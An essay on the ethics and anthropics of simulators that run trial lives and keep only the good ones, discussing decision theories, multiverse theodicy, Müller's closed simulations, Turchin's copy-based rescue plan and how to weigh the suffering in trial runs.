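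*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* tests these expectations by asking whether you would give up a chocolate bar before the draw so that one of the copies would get two if you won. The paper rejects this trade because the chance of winning is tiny and each copy matters only as a tiny part of an average. On this view, even two bars for every copy would be a bad trade, since the average copy would get only two bars and you would still be very unlikely to win. Someone who really expected to wake up a winner should take that second offer.

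We can adapt the puzzle to Dora by supposing that the simulator runs all 1,000 lives once and, when they reach sixty, makes 20 extra copies of each of the 200 people whose lives are going well. There will then be 4,200 people having a good old age and 800 having a bad one. If copies made later affect what Dora should expect at ten, she now has an 84% chance of a happy retirement. But the copying changes nothing that happens to anyone before sixty, and all 800 bad lives continue as they would have without it. Counting the later copies is probably a mistake, because it improves everyone's prospects at ten without helping any of the people whose lives go badly.

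A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* had been thinking about these questions since 1997 and, twelve years later, wasn't aware of any significant progress. The commenter suspected that anticipation is an evolved habit that will stop being useful once minds can copy and merge. They preferred updateless decision theory, which doesn't use anticipation, but admitted that many of our preferences depend on it. For example, if someone is going to torture you in an hour, should you spend the hour making copies of yourself who won't be tortured?

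### Timelines that a computer will rule out

A mind in a trial would like to know whether it is in one. This question came up over a scene in Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry panics when he discovers a Time-Turner. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on *Causal Universes* that the scene was partly a promise to readers that Harry wouldn't turn out to be living in a computer simulation. When he wrote the scene, he hadn't yet realized that a computer could handle a world with time travel, like Harry's, by searching through written-out histories.

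Another commenter recalls arguing with Yudkowsky about whether Harry could treat his own experience as evidence that he wasn't simulated, and in particular whether Harry could be sure he wasn't in a trial timeline that the computer would reject as inconsistent. The commenter doesn't remember Yudkowsky finding this plausible, but adds that he may not have understood which scenario it was about.

The commenter seems to be right, at least if the computer works by trial and error. Suppose it guesses who arrives at 8pm, runs the world until 9pm, and discards the hour if the person who then leaves doesn't match the guess. At 8:30, Harry is doing and thinking the same things whether or not the hour will be kept. If he is still there at 9:01, he has good evidence that it was kept, provided the computer discards failures immediately. If the computer only checks written-out strings, there may be nobody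 in the failed timelines to be mistaken. That depends on what checking does, which Harry can't find out by looking around.

A third commenter agrees that a process that imagines many futures and prunes the inconsistent ones would look the same from the inside as real time travel. But the commenter finds such a process less believable, because if it could prune futures by any rule, there is no obvious reason why it would keep only the ones that look like time travel.

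Harry can find out more if he tries to exploit the Time-Turner. In the story, he tries to solve a hard problem by getting the answer from his future self. He plans to send the same answer back if it is right and the next one on the list if it is wrong, so only a timeline with the right answer is consistent. If there are a million possible answers and the computer tries them one at a time, up to 999,999 Harrys will check the answer they receive and find that it is wrong. Each of them then knows that his timeline is doomed if he sticks to the plan.

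He could save it by breaking his own rule and sending the wrong answer back unchanged. This also means the computer may never reach the right answer. The commenters expect the first message to be something like "Do not mess with time", and one says it would take a brave engineer to treat this as a failed answer and send back "Do not mess with timf".

### Acting so as to be kept

Harry's choice decides whether his timeline survives, and a simulator might similarly decide whom to keep based on what they do. If Dora knows this, she could try to act in a way that makes the simulator keep her.

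Dora can prepare for a long life without believing that she will have one. A forum post co-written by Turchin discusses an investor who will benefit from a long-term investment only if humanity survives. The investor therefore needs to consider which investments would do well in that case, even if it is unlikely. Dora's pension is similar, since it matters only if the simulator doesn't stop simulating her before she retires.

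Her choice is also easy if her conduct causes the simulator to let her carry on. If a gift worth 5 to her would get her fifty more years worth +50, she should give it. The decision theories disagree when the simulator restarts the life instead of continuing it.

Suppose Dora's first thirty years are neutral, and she then has a chance to give the gift to a stranger. The simulator runs her life as a trial and stops it at thirty-one. If she gave the gift, the simulator runs the same life again from birth and this time lets her have the fifty good years. The two runs are identical up to the choice, so she chooses the same way in both, and she can't tell which run she is in.

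Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results. If Dora is selfish, she will reason that if this is the trial, she has only a year left whatever she does, and somebody else would live the long life. If it is the rerun, she has already passed. Either way, she is 5 better off keeping the gift, so she keeps it and there is never a rerun. If she cares about the person in the rerun as much as herself, giving in the trial causes a life worth 50 − 5 = 45, so she should give if the chance that she is in the trial is more than one in nine.

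Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. If Dora gives, she does so in two runs, one of which continues. Counting the runs equally, she can expect 0.5 × 50 − 5 = +20. If she keeps the gift, she must be in the trial and can expect nothing more, so she gives.

Under updateless decision theory, she chooses the policy with the best overall result, judged before she considers which run she is in. A policy of giving produces −5 in the trial and +45 in the rerun, for a total of +40, while keeping produces 0. So she gives under this theory too, and she doesn't need to know how likely she is to be in either run.

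The last two theories recommend different actions if Dora learns, during the trial, that she is in the trial. A selfish evidential Dora now keeps the gift, because giving it has become bad news for her. An updateless Dora still gives, because a policy of giving in trials produces the long life. She gives up 5 and will be dead in a year, while someone else gets the fifty good years.

People who can influence selection are also tempted to copy Adam's trick with the deer. Bostrom describes a version we might one day be able to try. Astronomers warn of a series of violent gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. A powerful world government decides that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, it can then be confident that the bursts won't come. Bostrom thinks non-causal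 decision theories would recommend the plan if the bursts are bad enough. Causal theories would reject it, unless we count the coincidence as a kind of causation.

Dora's version uses a lottery. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates whose lives are identical until the draw, and exactly one holds the winning ticket. Normally all of them would have good lives, worth +100 to the winner and +50 to each of the others, and the simulator would run each life a million more times, so Dora's chance of winning would be one in 1,000. But suppose she firmly intends to wreck her life if she loses, making it worth −30. The simulator will then run each of the 999 wrecked lives only once and the winner's life about a million times, so about 99.9% of the Doras buying a ticket will go on to win.

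Under causal decision theory, Dora should not do this, because her intention can't change which ticket wins. Evidential decision theory favors the plan beforehand, since the plan raises the average value of the runs from about 50 to almost 100. Under updateless decision theory, the answer depends on what Dora wants her policy to maximize. The plan raises the average but reduces the total from about 50 billion to about 100 million, because the simulator no longer repeats the other 999 lives.

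The plan also works only if the losers wreck their lives. An evidential Dora who has just lost would have no reason to wreck hers, and if she can foresee this, she can't firmly intend to do it. An updateless Dora who cares about the average would wreck her life.

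## Creating only good universes, and whether the others exist anyway

A simulator with enough computing power could select whole universes instead of single lives. The obvious standard is the total value of the lives in a universe, since a ban on terrible moments would probably rule out every universe with many people. But a universe can have a positive total even if most of its people have bad lives. If 200 people have lives worth +50 and 300 have lives worth −30, the total is 10,000 − 9,000 = +1,000. This universe passes, although 300 of its 500 people would have been better off never existing.

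### Why a good God might create a flawed universe

Philosophers of religion discussed this kind of selection long before computers existed, when asking why a good God would create a universe with so much suffering. A theodicy is an explanation of why God allows evil. According to the multiverse theodicy, God creates every universe in which the good outweighs the bad, including ours.

Pittard (2022), in *The Skeptical Challenge of the Theistic Multiverse*, finds the main idea in Augustine, who thought that if you can imagine something better than our world, you can be sure God has made that too. If God could create only one universe, he would need a reason to choose ours over a happier one. If he can create as many as he likes without giving anything up, he can create both, and the only question about ours is whether it is better than nothing.

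The blogger Scott Alexander turned this into a short story, *Answer to Job*, which is in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…* Job asks why God didn't create a universe where everyone is happy, and God says that he did. Job then asks why God didn't make a second one instead of Job's. God answers that two identical universes would be one universe, so a copy would add nothing. He says he had already made all the different happy universes, and could add more good only by making universes with some suffering in them.

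Pittard describes an argument that God couldn't make every good universe. Suppose a good universe could contain any number of particles of a certain kind, including any infinite number. If God had made all of these universes, they would contain some total number of these particles, N. But 2^N is always larger than N, even for infinite numbers, so none of them could contain 2^N particles, and God would have left out a possible good universe that did. This does little to weaken the theodicy, because God could still make every universe in any given set, so he would never have to give up a particular happy universe to make room for Job's.

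The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks that copies do add value, and objects that God should have made another copy of a very good universe instead of one like ours. Pittard replies that God can create our universe as well as any number of copies of a better one. If a man smiles at a toddler in a grocery store, it would be odd to complain that he should have given money to an orphanage instead, because he can do both. If Pittard is right, the story doesn't need its premise about copies, because God has a reason to make Job's universe whether or not copies add value.

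Our simulator does have to choose which universes to run, since a year of computer time used on a universe worth +1,000 can't also be used on one worth +10,000. So Monton's objection works against a simulator even if it fails against God.

There is also a moral objection to creating flawed universes. In an example from the philosopher William Rowe, a fawn is burned in a forest fire and dies slowly. God could have created an otherwise identical universe in which the fawn felt nothing. Pittard calls the fawn's pain pointless, and the universe that contains it faulty, if the universe without the pain would be better. He argues that even if God must prevent any harm that makes creation as a whole worse, God might still create faulty universes for variety. Aquinas thought that an angel and a stone were better than two angels. Similarly, people who help each other through disasters may have virtues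 and friendships that nobody has in a perfect universe.

This comes close to excusing any cruelty. Suppose a simulator writes an hour of torture into the otherwise happy life of a man called Ivan. When Ivan complains, the simulator replies that the same life without the torture is running on another computer, that the man living it is somebody else, and that the alternative for Ivan was not to exist. This excuse covers only suffering that the creator planned before Ivan existed, so it doesn't excuse anyone who decides to torture him later, and it gives the 300 people with bad lives no reason to be grateful. But it would allow a creator to add an hour of torture to every good life, which is a good reason to expect more of a creator than a positive total.

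### Universes that deceive their inhabitants

Pittard's own objection is that with such a low standard, believers can't trust their memories. A universe that began five years ago, with fossils and people who seem to remember their childhoods, could contain plenty of happiness, and so could one whose laws of physics will break down at midnight. If God creates every universe that is good overall, he creates these too, and some people in them are having exactly the experiences you are having now.

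Pittard thinks deceptive universes probably outnumber honest ones, because your beliefs could be badly wrong in many ways but right in comparatively few. He can't show this by counting, as there are infinitely many of both. Instead he asks us to imagine that explorers bring back an object from an alien civilization. They say that either it is furry and red, or it isn't furry and is blue, green or yellow. There are infinitely many possible objects of each kind, but the second kind seems more likely because it allows more variety.

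Ordinary skeptics only claim that you might be deceived, so it is reasonable to ask them for evidence, but here the believers' own theory provides it. Pittard concludes only that people who accept the multiverse theodicy should doubt that their childhood happened, unless they can explain why God would leave out the deceptive universes.

They could say that it would be wrong for God to deceive anyone. Pittard isn't convinced, because God could create a five-year-old universe without intending to deceive the people in it, who would otherwise never have existed. Pittard finds another reply more promising: God wants to be friends with the people he creates. You can hardly be special to God if infinitely many others have exactly your thoughts and feelings, so God has to choose between a deceived version of you and an undeceived one. God will usually prefer the undeceived one, unless the deception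 has a purpose, such as letting people show courage in the face of suffering that isn't real. But friendship also requires trust, and Pittard suggests that nobody could have good reason to trust a God who deceived people on a large scale in other universes.

This reply may weaken the theodicy more than Pittard admits. If God can't create both a deceived you and an undeceived you, perhaps he also can't create both Ivan's life with the torture and a nearly identical life without it. He would then have to choose between them, and it is hard to see why he would choose the life with the torture. Pittard could answer that the torture changes Ivan enough for both men to be special, as identical twins are to their parents. But then the torture can't be a small blemish on an otherwise unchanged life.

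A simulator has an extra reason to create deceptive universes, because simulating five years takes much less computation than simulating fourteen billion. If the simulator selected only for happiness, the people in the kept universes would have even more reason to doubt their memories than Pittard's believers have.

### Blaming the simulators

Bostrom raises the "farfetched" idea that simulators might skip our pain and give us false memories of it. Pittard reports that Todd DeRose (2020) recommends a religious version, in which God deceives us this way, as a defense against the argument from evil. Pittard thinks that if belief in God made such deception likely, this would be a serious problem for the belief.

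The philosopher Barry Dainton argues that if we live in a simulation, whoever made it is to blame for earthquakes and diseases, and God might allow them for the same reason he allows human wrongdoing, which is that he values free choice. Dustin Crummett has also written in support of this approach. It holds the simulators responsible for what they do to us, so it doesn't excuse cruelty. But it leaves open the usual question of why God doesn't stop them. Anyone who accepts the approach should also think that a simulator who runs bad trial lives is doing something wrong.

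### If nobody needs to run the program

The theodicies assume that a universe exists only if someone creates it. Kochanski questions this using two numbers he generated by tossing coins, whose sum was determined before he calculated it. He concludes that a calculation whose result affects nothing else requires no resources.

If a simulated universe is just a very long calculation, everything that happens in it should be a calculation too. Suppose someone gives you a disc containing the program and the starting data, but no computer on Earth is powerful enough to run it. Kochanski argues that the lack of a computer can't change who is born in that universe, or whom they love.

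A program nobody has run could contain a mistake or produce a universe without life. Kochanski answers this objection with his super-simulator, which keeps changing the rules until it finds life. The super-simulator is also a program, so what it would find is already settled, and nobody needs to run it either. If we added a test for happiness, it would be a complete procedure for outcome selection. On this argument, the happy people it would keep and the miserable people it would reject are equally real before anyone runs it.

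But the fact that something would happen doesn't show that it does happen. A glass that would break if you dropped it can still be in one piece. Likewise, even if running a program would produce someone with a toothache, it doesn't follow that anyone has one. Under Step 3 of the argument against selection, computing a life is enough for someone to live it, but this doesn't imply that anyone lives a life that nobody computes.

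Kochanski himself resists the conclusion that every possible world exists, using what he calls the argument from density. However similar another possible world is to ours, there is always one that is more similar. So whenever you choose to do something, there is a possible world that matches ours in every observable detail up to that moment, but where "you" do the opposite. If all possible worlds exist, both choices happen, and neither is more authentic than the other. Kochanski admits that this isn't a contradiction, but says it conflicts with our experience of ourselves as beings who think and decide. He adds that even if the idea feels right to you, there are infinitely many versions of you to whom it doesn't.

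He infers that some universes must exist while others, including most simulations, don't, but it isn't obvious what makes the difference. He considers whether it could be the data, since creating his two numbers took over 500 coin tosses, and simulating the collision of two galaxies would take billions of numbers. A simulation never contains more information than it started with, so simulations within simulations would form a hierarchy. But he sees no level that we could call real in a way the others are not. He suspects that anyone who asks where reality comes from will end up talking about God.

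The argument from density doesn't show that choices are pointless. If you pull a child out of a pond, that child survives, whatever your double does in another world. The argument is more of a problem for people who want to improve the total, because if every possible life exists exactly once, the total is the same whatever anyone does.

### Looking through a window

In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr accepts the conclusion that Kochanski rejects. He takes it from Tegmark, who hypothesizes that all possible mathematical objects exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* gives the Game of Life as an example of such an object, because it consists of a starting condition and some simple rules. Our universe could be another, with the Big Bang as its starting condition and the laws of physics as its rules.

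Regehr likes this view partly because it means he doesn't have to explain why the equations of our universe are special. He thinks of simulations as windows into worlds that exist anyway. In his view, even a world where the programmer makes a burning bush appear exists in its own right, although Regehr expects such worlds to be less common because their laws are complicated.

If simulations are windows onto lives that exist anyway, a simulator who runs 800 bad lives is only looking at them, and refusing to run them would help nobody. But a commenter points out that this doesn't settle whether a simulated being is aware. In the same way, knowing that the multiverse contains every possible painful punch wouldn't help someone find out whether a particular punch hurt.

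The same reply works against using the view to excuse simulated torture. Tegmark's hypothesis covers our own world too. If it implied that torture on a computer is harmless, it would imply the same about torture in a basement, because a world with that torture in it would exist whatever the torturer did. Hardly anyone would accept this. So people who believe in the mathematical universe have to explain what the torturer in the basement changes, and then ask whether a simulator changes it too.

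### Changing the measure of a life

One answer is that our actions change measure, the weight of a world or an experience among all those that exist. A common way to assign measure uses the lengths of computer programs. A program of n bits contributes a weight of 1 in 2^n to whatever it produces, so each extra bit halves the weight. Regehr needs roughly this weighting to make worlds with burning bushes rare.

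A simulated life can get its measure from two kinds of program. One kind produces the simulated world directly. The other produces our universe and then picks out the computer running the life, so it contributes only if somebody runs the simulation. Suppose that for a simple world, the shortest program of the first kind is 1,000 bits long and the shortest of the second kind is 1,010. Running the life would then add one part in 1,024 to its measure, or about 0.1%.

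Now suppose the simulator keeps interfering with the world. A program that produces that world directly has to include every interference, which might increase its length to 1,030 bits. The route through our universe still takes only 1,010 bits, because our universe already contains the simulator and its interference. Running the life would then multiply its measure by about a million.

This also suggests that by deciding against torture, the torturer in the basement makes it true that the world with the torture has less weight. If our universe has simple laws and they settle what he will do, only one of his choices is compatible with the short program that produces our universe. A world just like ours except that he chooses differently has less weight because it needs a longer program, which makes an exception for him.

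Nobody knows whether morality has anything to do with the lengths of programs. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and changing the language could easily add or remove twenty bits, enough to turn a trivial effect into a factor of a million. Still, someone who believes that everything exists needs something like measure to explain why anyone should avoid hurting people.

### Whether copies add anything

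Counting copies is a simpler way to measure what a simulator adds. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether running the same good life N times is about N times as valuable as running it once, or only about as valuable. He imagines simulating a woman called Alice and her surroundings on computers with no contact with the outside world. Every run uses the same list of random numbers, so the runs are identical. They could take place at the same time or one after another. The programmers could instead simulate N different people.

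The choice matters because N runs of Alice would need only one brain scan, while N different people would need N scans. So if copies are as good as new people, programmers who wanted to do as much good as possible would fill their computers with copies of Alice.

Running and discarding depends on the same question. In the batch of 1,000 lives, the 200 good ones have already happened once, during the trials. Running them again adds 10,000 if copies count, and nothing if they don't.

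Pittard quotes Parfit's remark that the Louvre would be worse if it swapped its weaker paintings for extra copies of the *Mona Lisa*, which seems to support variety. But paintings are there for visitors, who would get bored of seeing the same one. Alice's life is good for Alice, and she won't enjoy it any less because somebody else has already lived it.

In an essay quoted in *Storytime with Rationalist Rabbi Scott Alexander*, Alexander suggests a more radical reason for not counting copies. If consciousness is a mathematical object, two copies of the same consciousness might be impossible, just as there is only one number 7 even if you write it on two pieces of paper.

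The view that identical experiences count only once is much harder to believe about pain. If it were true, then once one person had tortured Alice in a simulation, everybody else could run the same torture without doing any harm. And if the universe is big enough, every possible hour of agony has probably already happened somewhere, so no torturer would make anything worse. None of the arguments for not counting copies seems strong enough to justify that conclusion.

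However, counting copies is also hard. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin mentions Yudkowsky's "ebborians", imaginary beings whose minds have a thickness and can split. The same problem arises with an ordinary computer. Suppose one is simulating Alice's toothache, and all its wires are twice as thick as they need to be. We could slide a thin sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire and get two computers, each doing exactly what the original did. If this doubles the amount of pain, then adding insulation creates pain without changing anything Alice could notice. If the pain was already double, then the amount of pain depends on how thick the wires are. Turchin notes that this idea, taken further, suggests that minds whose computations use more energy may count for more.

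A simulator can avoid some of these problems by choosing many different good lives instead of repeating a few. The value of the kept lives then doesn't depend on how we count copies, though the bad trials are still a problem.

### Müller's closed simulations

Müller's *Law without law* (2019) gives a much more detailed argument that running a simulation can be harmless. His theory starts with a string of bits that describes everything an observer perceives and remembers at one moment, consciously or not, and doesn't assume an external world. What the observer experiences next depends only on this string, and the continuations that are easiest to compress are the most likely. Müller proves that, under certain assumptions, observers' experiences will look as though they come from an external world with simple laws.

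On this theory, what will probably happen to someone in a simulation can differ from what they will probably experience. Müller's example is a guinea pig called Alice, who is happily eating cabbage in a simulation that is about to put her through a painful medical procedure. An observer of the simulation knows that the pain is coming. But Alice's next experience depends on every program that could have produced her experiences so far, and the simulation is only one of these. If it has little weight, Alice will probably experience something else. Müller calls the simulated Alice a probabilistic zombie, meaning that the simulation is a bad guide to what the Alice who was eating cabbage will experience next, not that there is no experience in the simulation.

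As a simplified example, suppose two programs fit all of Alice's experiences so far, a 100-bit program in which she keeps eating and the 120-bit simulation. The shorter program has about a million times as much weight, so the chance that Alice will feel the pain is about one in a million. Now suppose the painful procedure is postponed, and the simulation correctly predicts the next 40 bits of Alice's experience while the shorter program gives each bit a probability of one half. The shorter program's weight falls by a factor of 2^40 relative to the simulation's, which makes the simulation about a million times more likely. Müller therefore expects very simple minds, but not minds with long and detailed histories, to be probabilistic zombies.

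The pain of an Alice with a detailed history is real, but Müller argues that we don't cause it if the simulation is closed. A closed simulation receives no outside information after it starts, except perhaps random numbers. The length of its program and how well it fits Alice's past are mathematical facts, so Alice is just as likely to feel the pain whether or not anyone runs it. Müller says running a closed simulation "merely displays" a world, and compares it to watching a war documentary, which doesn't affect the soldiers in it.

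In an open simulation, by contrast, programmers keep intervening or talk to Alice, so the simplest program that produces her experiences has to include part of our world. Our actions then affect what she feels, and Müller thinks torturing her would be mind crime.

Our simulator could therefore run all 1,000 candidates in closed trials and find the bad lives without hurting anyone. But rerunning the 200 good lives in closed simulations wouldn't benefit the people in them. To do that, the simulator would have to open the simulations and influence what happened next, and those lives might then go differently than they did in the trials.

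Müller's argument doesn't excuse ordinary cruelty, because real guinea pigs constantly receive information from their surroundings, including from anyone who hurts them. But it strangely implies that a programmer who types a command to torture Alice at noon commits a crime, while one who writes the same command into the program the night before and goes home only displays a world in which the torture happens.

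The theory may be able to avoid this. A program that contains an elaborate plan for torture is long, and there may be a shorter way to produce Alice's experiences by simulating our world, where a sadist thought of the plan. In that case running the program would matter, as it did for the life that took 1,030 bits to produce directly. Müller also thinks there should be a gradual transition between open and closed simulations. But if the details someone chooses in advance can make a simulation partly open, the simulations of a simulator's carefully designed candidates may be partly open too, and their trials would no longer be clearly harmless.

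It also matters whether the theory is true. Sienicki's *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026) separates what Müller has proved from what he predicts. The strongest theorems are about a simplified model in which minds never forget anything. The claims about simulations depend on the theory's assumptions and don't follow from physics or computer science alone. According to the theory, people in a simulation may have further experiences after it is shut down, but Sienicki warns against assuming that this makes shutting it down harmless. A rule for predicting experiences doesn't determine which experiences matter or what we owe to anyone.

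### Outnumbering past suffering

Müller thinks the number of copies doesn't affect what anyone should expect. In one of his examples, 10^90 copies of a man called Bob form by chance in a vast universe, and each is about to have a bizarre experience. He argues that Bob can ignore them. Turchin assumes that the number does affect what people should expect, and he uses this assumption to plan a rescue of people who suffered in the past.

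Suppose a woman is dying painfully of cancer at midnight. In the distant future, a benevolent AI creates 1,000 people who remember everything she remembered at midnight, but who learn one second later that they are cured. Turchin assumes that being the same person depends only on memory and similarity, so all 1,000 are continuations of her, as is the woman still in pain. If she should reason as if she were equally likely to become any of them, her chance of relief is 1,000 in 1,001, or about 99.9%. Even if the AI made only one copy per second, her chance of still being the original would halve every second, falling to 1 in 1,024 after ten seconds.

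The AI doesn't know who suffered or what they remembered, so Turchin suggests that it generate minds at random until it has covered everyone who could have existed. This would take an enormous amount of computing power, so he proposes that benevolent AIs in many universes divide the work without communicating, each choosing a random part of it.

Turchin assumes that every possible mind already exists somewhere, including copies of the woman who learn that they are cured. He still thinks the AI should make more of these copies to increase their proportion, because the existing ones have so little measure that she is very unlikely to become one of them.

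In an earlier version of the plan, the AI copied people while they were still in pain, so that they wouldn't know whether they were about to be rescued. Turchin accepted the objection that this would create 1,000 extra moments of agony for each original one, and changed the plan so that the copies start one moment later, with a memory of the pain. He also suggests copying people just before the pain starts, though this wouldn't help much with a long illness, because most of its moments come after other painful ones.

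The revised plan no longer adds pain on purpose, but it doesn't remove any. If the woman suffered for an hour after midnight, that hour stays the same however many copies the AI creates. Turchin acknowledges that his plan needs the same "anthropic magic" as using copies to win the lottery in *The Anthropic Trilemma*. The plan also has the same weakness as Dora's extra runs, which improved the odds for every girl in her position but didn't help any of the 800 whose lives went badly.

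If the plan worked, it would also give torturers a very good excuse. A torturer with a large enough computer could hurt someone for an hour, create 1,000 relieved copies for every second of it, and claim that the victim had almost certainly escaped after the first second, though the person still being tortured would disagree. Someone who accepts Turchin's assumptions could reply that the torturer should have created the happy people without the torture. That is true, but the same objection applies to a simulator who runs bad trial lives.

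Turchin warns that a mistake in carrying out his proposal could increase suffering, that the same resources might create much happier people from scratch, and that nobody should have an AI carry out the plan until the AI is superintelligent and has proved to be benevolent. The plan is meant for people nobody can reach any other way. A simulator can reach the people in its own trials, so it doesn't need 1,000 copies to give one of them a painless next moment.

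## The ethics of trial lives

Suppose the simulator has to run the whole batch of 200 good lives (+50 each) and 800 bad ones (−30 each) in full, and then runs the good ones again. If the trials are conscious, they total −14,000 and the final runs add 10,000, which leaves −4,000. Whether the simulator may do this depends on more than the total, because philosophers disagree about whether one person's happiness can make up for another's misery, and about whether there is any reason to create happy people at all.

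### Adding up the lives

A total utilitarian wants the greatest possible sum of welfare, whoever has it. This batch's total is below 0, the total for running nothing, so a total utilitarian would refuse to run it. But Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, the simulator can raise the total to +6,000 by running the good lives twice after the trials instead of once. The 800 miserable people are no better off, but a total utilitarian now has to prefer the procedure to doing nothing.

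The extra lives don't have to be very good. The 200 kept lives are worth 10,000 in total, and 100,001 lives worth +0.1 each are worth slightly more, so a total utilitarian has to prefer the much larger population, whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most moral philosophers still agree that it is repugnant, although some reply that almost every credible theory has an implication of this kind. Trials make it harder to accept, because the simulator could make up for the 800 bad lives with over 240,000 of these barely good ones.

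A strict negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering, and would refuse to run the trials even if 999 of the lives were good and one was bad. This view protects the people in the trials better than any other way of adding up welfare, but it also rules out the kept lives if they contain even a toothache. It seems to imply that painlessly ending all life would be good because it would prevent all future suffering, which hardly anyone accepts. A milder version gives suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness, and Bostrom and Shulman want to put great weight on reducing severe suffering. If suffering counts double, the trials come to 10,000 − 48,000 = −38,000, and the simulator would have to run each good life four times afterwards to end up above zero.

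Many people hold a view in between, that it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to be miserable but not wrong to decide against having a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. On this view, the misery of the 800 is a strong reason against running the trials, and the happiness of the 200 is no reason in favor. A negative utilitarian would agree about the batch but disagree about Anna, who had a wonderful youth and a terrible middle age. The asymmetry is usually about whole lives, so Anna's good years can outweigh her bad ones, and creating her does no wrong.

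The asymmetry has trouble with risk. Any large population will include somebody whose life is miserable, and if the happiness of all the others doesn't count in favor of creating them, one bad life in a million is enough to make creating the population wrong, unless people who already exist would benefit. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) mentions a version that avoids this by letting good lives offset bad ones. On this version, there is no reason to create happy people for their own sake, but there is a duty to keep the total from falling below zero. A simulator who had already run the trials would therefore have to run good lives until they had made up the 14,000, and could then stop. This version treats risk more reasonably, but it brings back the total utilitarian's excuse, since the simulator could again plan the 800 bad lives and offset them with other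 people's happiness.

### The non-identity problem

On a person-affecting view, nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the view by saying that we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. On this view, it is also wrong to create the 800 bad lives, because each is bad for the person living it, and there is no duty to create the 200 good ones.

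Parfit's non-identity problem is the main objection to this view. If your parents had conceived a child a month later, or perhaps even a second later, a different sperm would have fertilized the egg, and somebody else would have been born. In one of Parfit's examples, a community uses up its natural resources. The quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries and much lower after that. But the decision also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually nobody alive would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. As long as their lives are worth living, the decision hasn't made any of them worse off. It still seems clearly wrong, and a person-affecting view can't easily explain why.

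Outcome selection is mostly a choice about which people will exist, and it doesn't make any of them happier. Suppose the simulator can use the same resources to create either 200 people with lives worth +5 or 200 different people with lives worth +50. If it creates the first group, nobody in it can complain of being worse off, because they would otherwise not have existed. So a person-affecting view gives the simulator a reason to avoid lives worth less than zero, but no reason to look for the best lives above zero.

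A simulator might also use the non-identity problem as a defense, arguing that the people in its trials would never have existed otherwise. This works fairly well for Ben, whose mildly pleasant life had a total of 7. A simulator that requires 10 will run him only once, but that trial gave him a life worth living and was his only chance of one. The defense doesn't work for the 800, because it covers only flawed lives that are still worth having, and theirs are worse than no life at all.

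Simulators can also use this defense less often than parents can. Sperm and eggs don't survive for long, so parents who wait for better times will have a different child. But a starting state can be stored for a thousand years without changing, so the simulator could put the same newborn in a safer town, or remove the truck that would later kill her husband. If the simulator knows about the truck and leaves it in, it makes that particular woman worse off than she would otherwise have been.

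The simulator can't defend the bad lives by pointing to the good ones either. A patient who goes through a painful operation also gets the cure. But if the simulator discards a man after a miserable life and then runs a happy life for a woman, he gets nothing from her happiness. She isn't a later stage of him, she has none of his memories, and his life would have been exactly as bad if the simulator had never run hers. Even with the two women whose lives were identical for forty years, until the truck killed one husband and missed the other, the widow's life is no better for the other woman's continued marriage.

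Some philosophers try to solve the non-identity problem by arguing that we can harm or wrong people without making them worse off. They could say that the simulator wronged Ben on his worst days, even though he was glad to be alive. Others look at the motives of whoever made the choice, and might object that the simulator created Ben only to find out whether he was good enough to create.

### Using people to find things out

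That complaint is close to Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. The simulator uses the 800 as measuring instruments. It finds out that their lives are bad by making them live those lives, and it does so for the benefit of other people or itself.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend a conception of persons that supports this objection. They take it from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that being a person in politics depends on two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for having and pursuing a conception of the good. Persons are sources of valid claims, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that we owe them more than pleasant feelings and the prevention of unpleasant ones. If so, the simulator can't decide whether the experiment is permissible just by adding up welfare, because the 800 have a claim against being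 made miserable for an experiment, and other people's happiness doesn't remove that claim.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience. They don't think today's AI systems are persons, and they expect artificial persons to have different claims from ours. But an accurately simulated human would presumably have both capacities, so the simulator may owe that person something even if nobody in the trial feels anything.

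The length of a life also matters on this view, because a person exercises the two capacities over a whole life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore think that a language model running for a few minutes could be sentient but is much less clearly a person. Someone who objects to trials only because they violate the rights of persons might then have little reason to oppose a million very short ones, even if each contained a minute of agony, while a utilitarian would be horrified by them.

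The appeal to rights is weakest for the 200 good trials. The simulator ran those people to learn something too, and they couldn't have consented before they existed. If that wronged them, then parents who have a child partly to help on the farm wrong the child. It seems better to say that the simulator uses people merely as a means when it sacrifices them, and that it hasn't sacrificed anyone whose life went well. Another difficulty is that a strict right would forbid one bad trial even if that trial would save a million people from the same misery.

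### If the trials might not be conscious

So far the trials have been conscious for certain. Let c be the probability that they are, and assume that the final runs definitely are. The final runs are worth 10,000, and the trials are worth −14,000 if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't, so

expected value = 10,000 − 14,000c

This is positive if c is below about 0.71. If only the suffering in the trials counts, the expected value is 10,000 − 24,000c, which is positive if c is below about 0.42. There could be a good reason to leave out the happiness in the trials, because the final runs repeat the 200 good trials exactly, and someone who thinks that a repeated life adds nothing will count those lives only once.

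| What counts | Expected value | Worth doing if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| All happiness and suffering equally | 10,000 − 14,000c | 0.71 |
| In the trials, only the suffering | 10,000 − 24,000c | 0.42 |
| Everything, but suffering counts double | 10,000 − 38,000c | 0.26 |
| Everything, but suffering counts ten times | 10,000 − 230,000c | 0.04 |
| Only bad lives, as under the asymmetry | −24,000c | Never |

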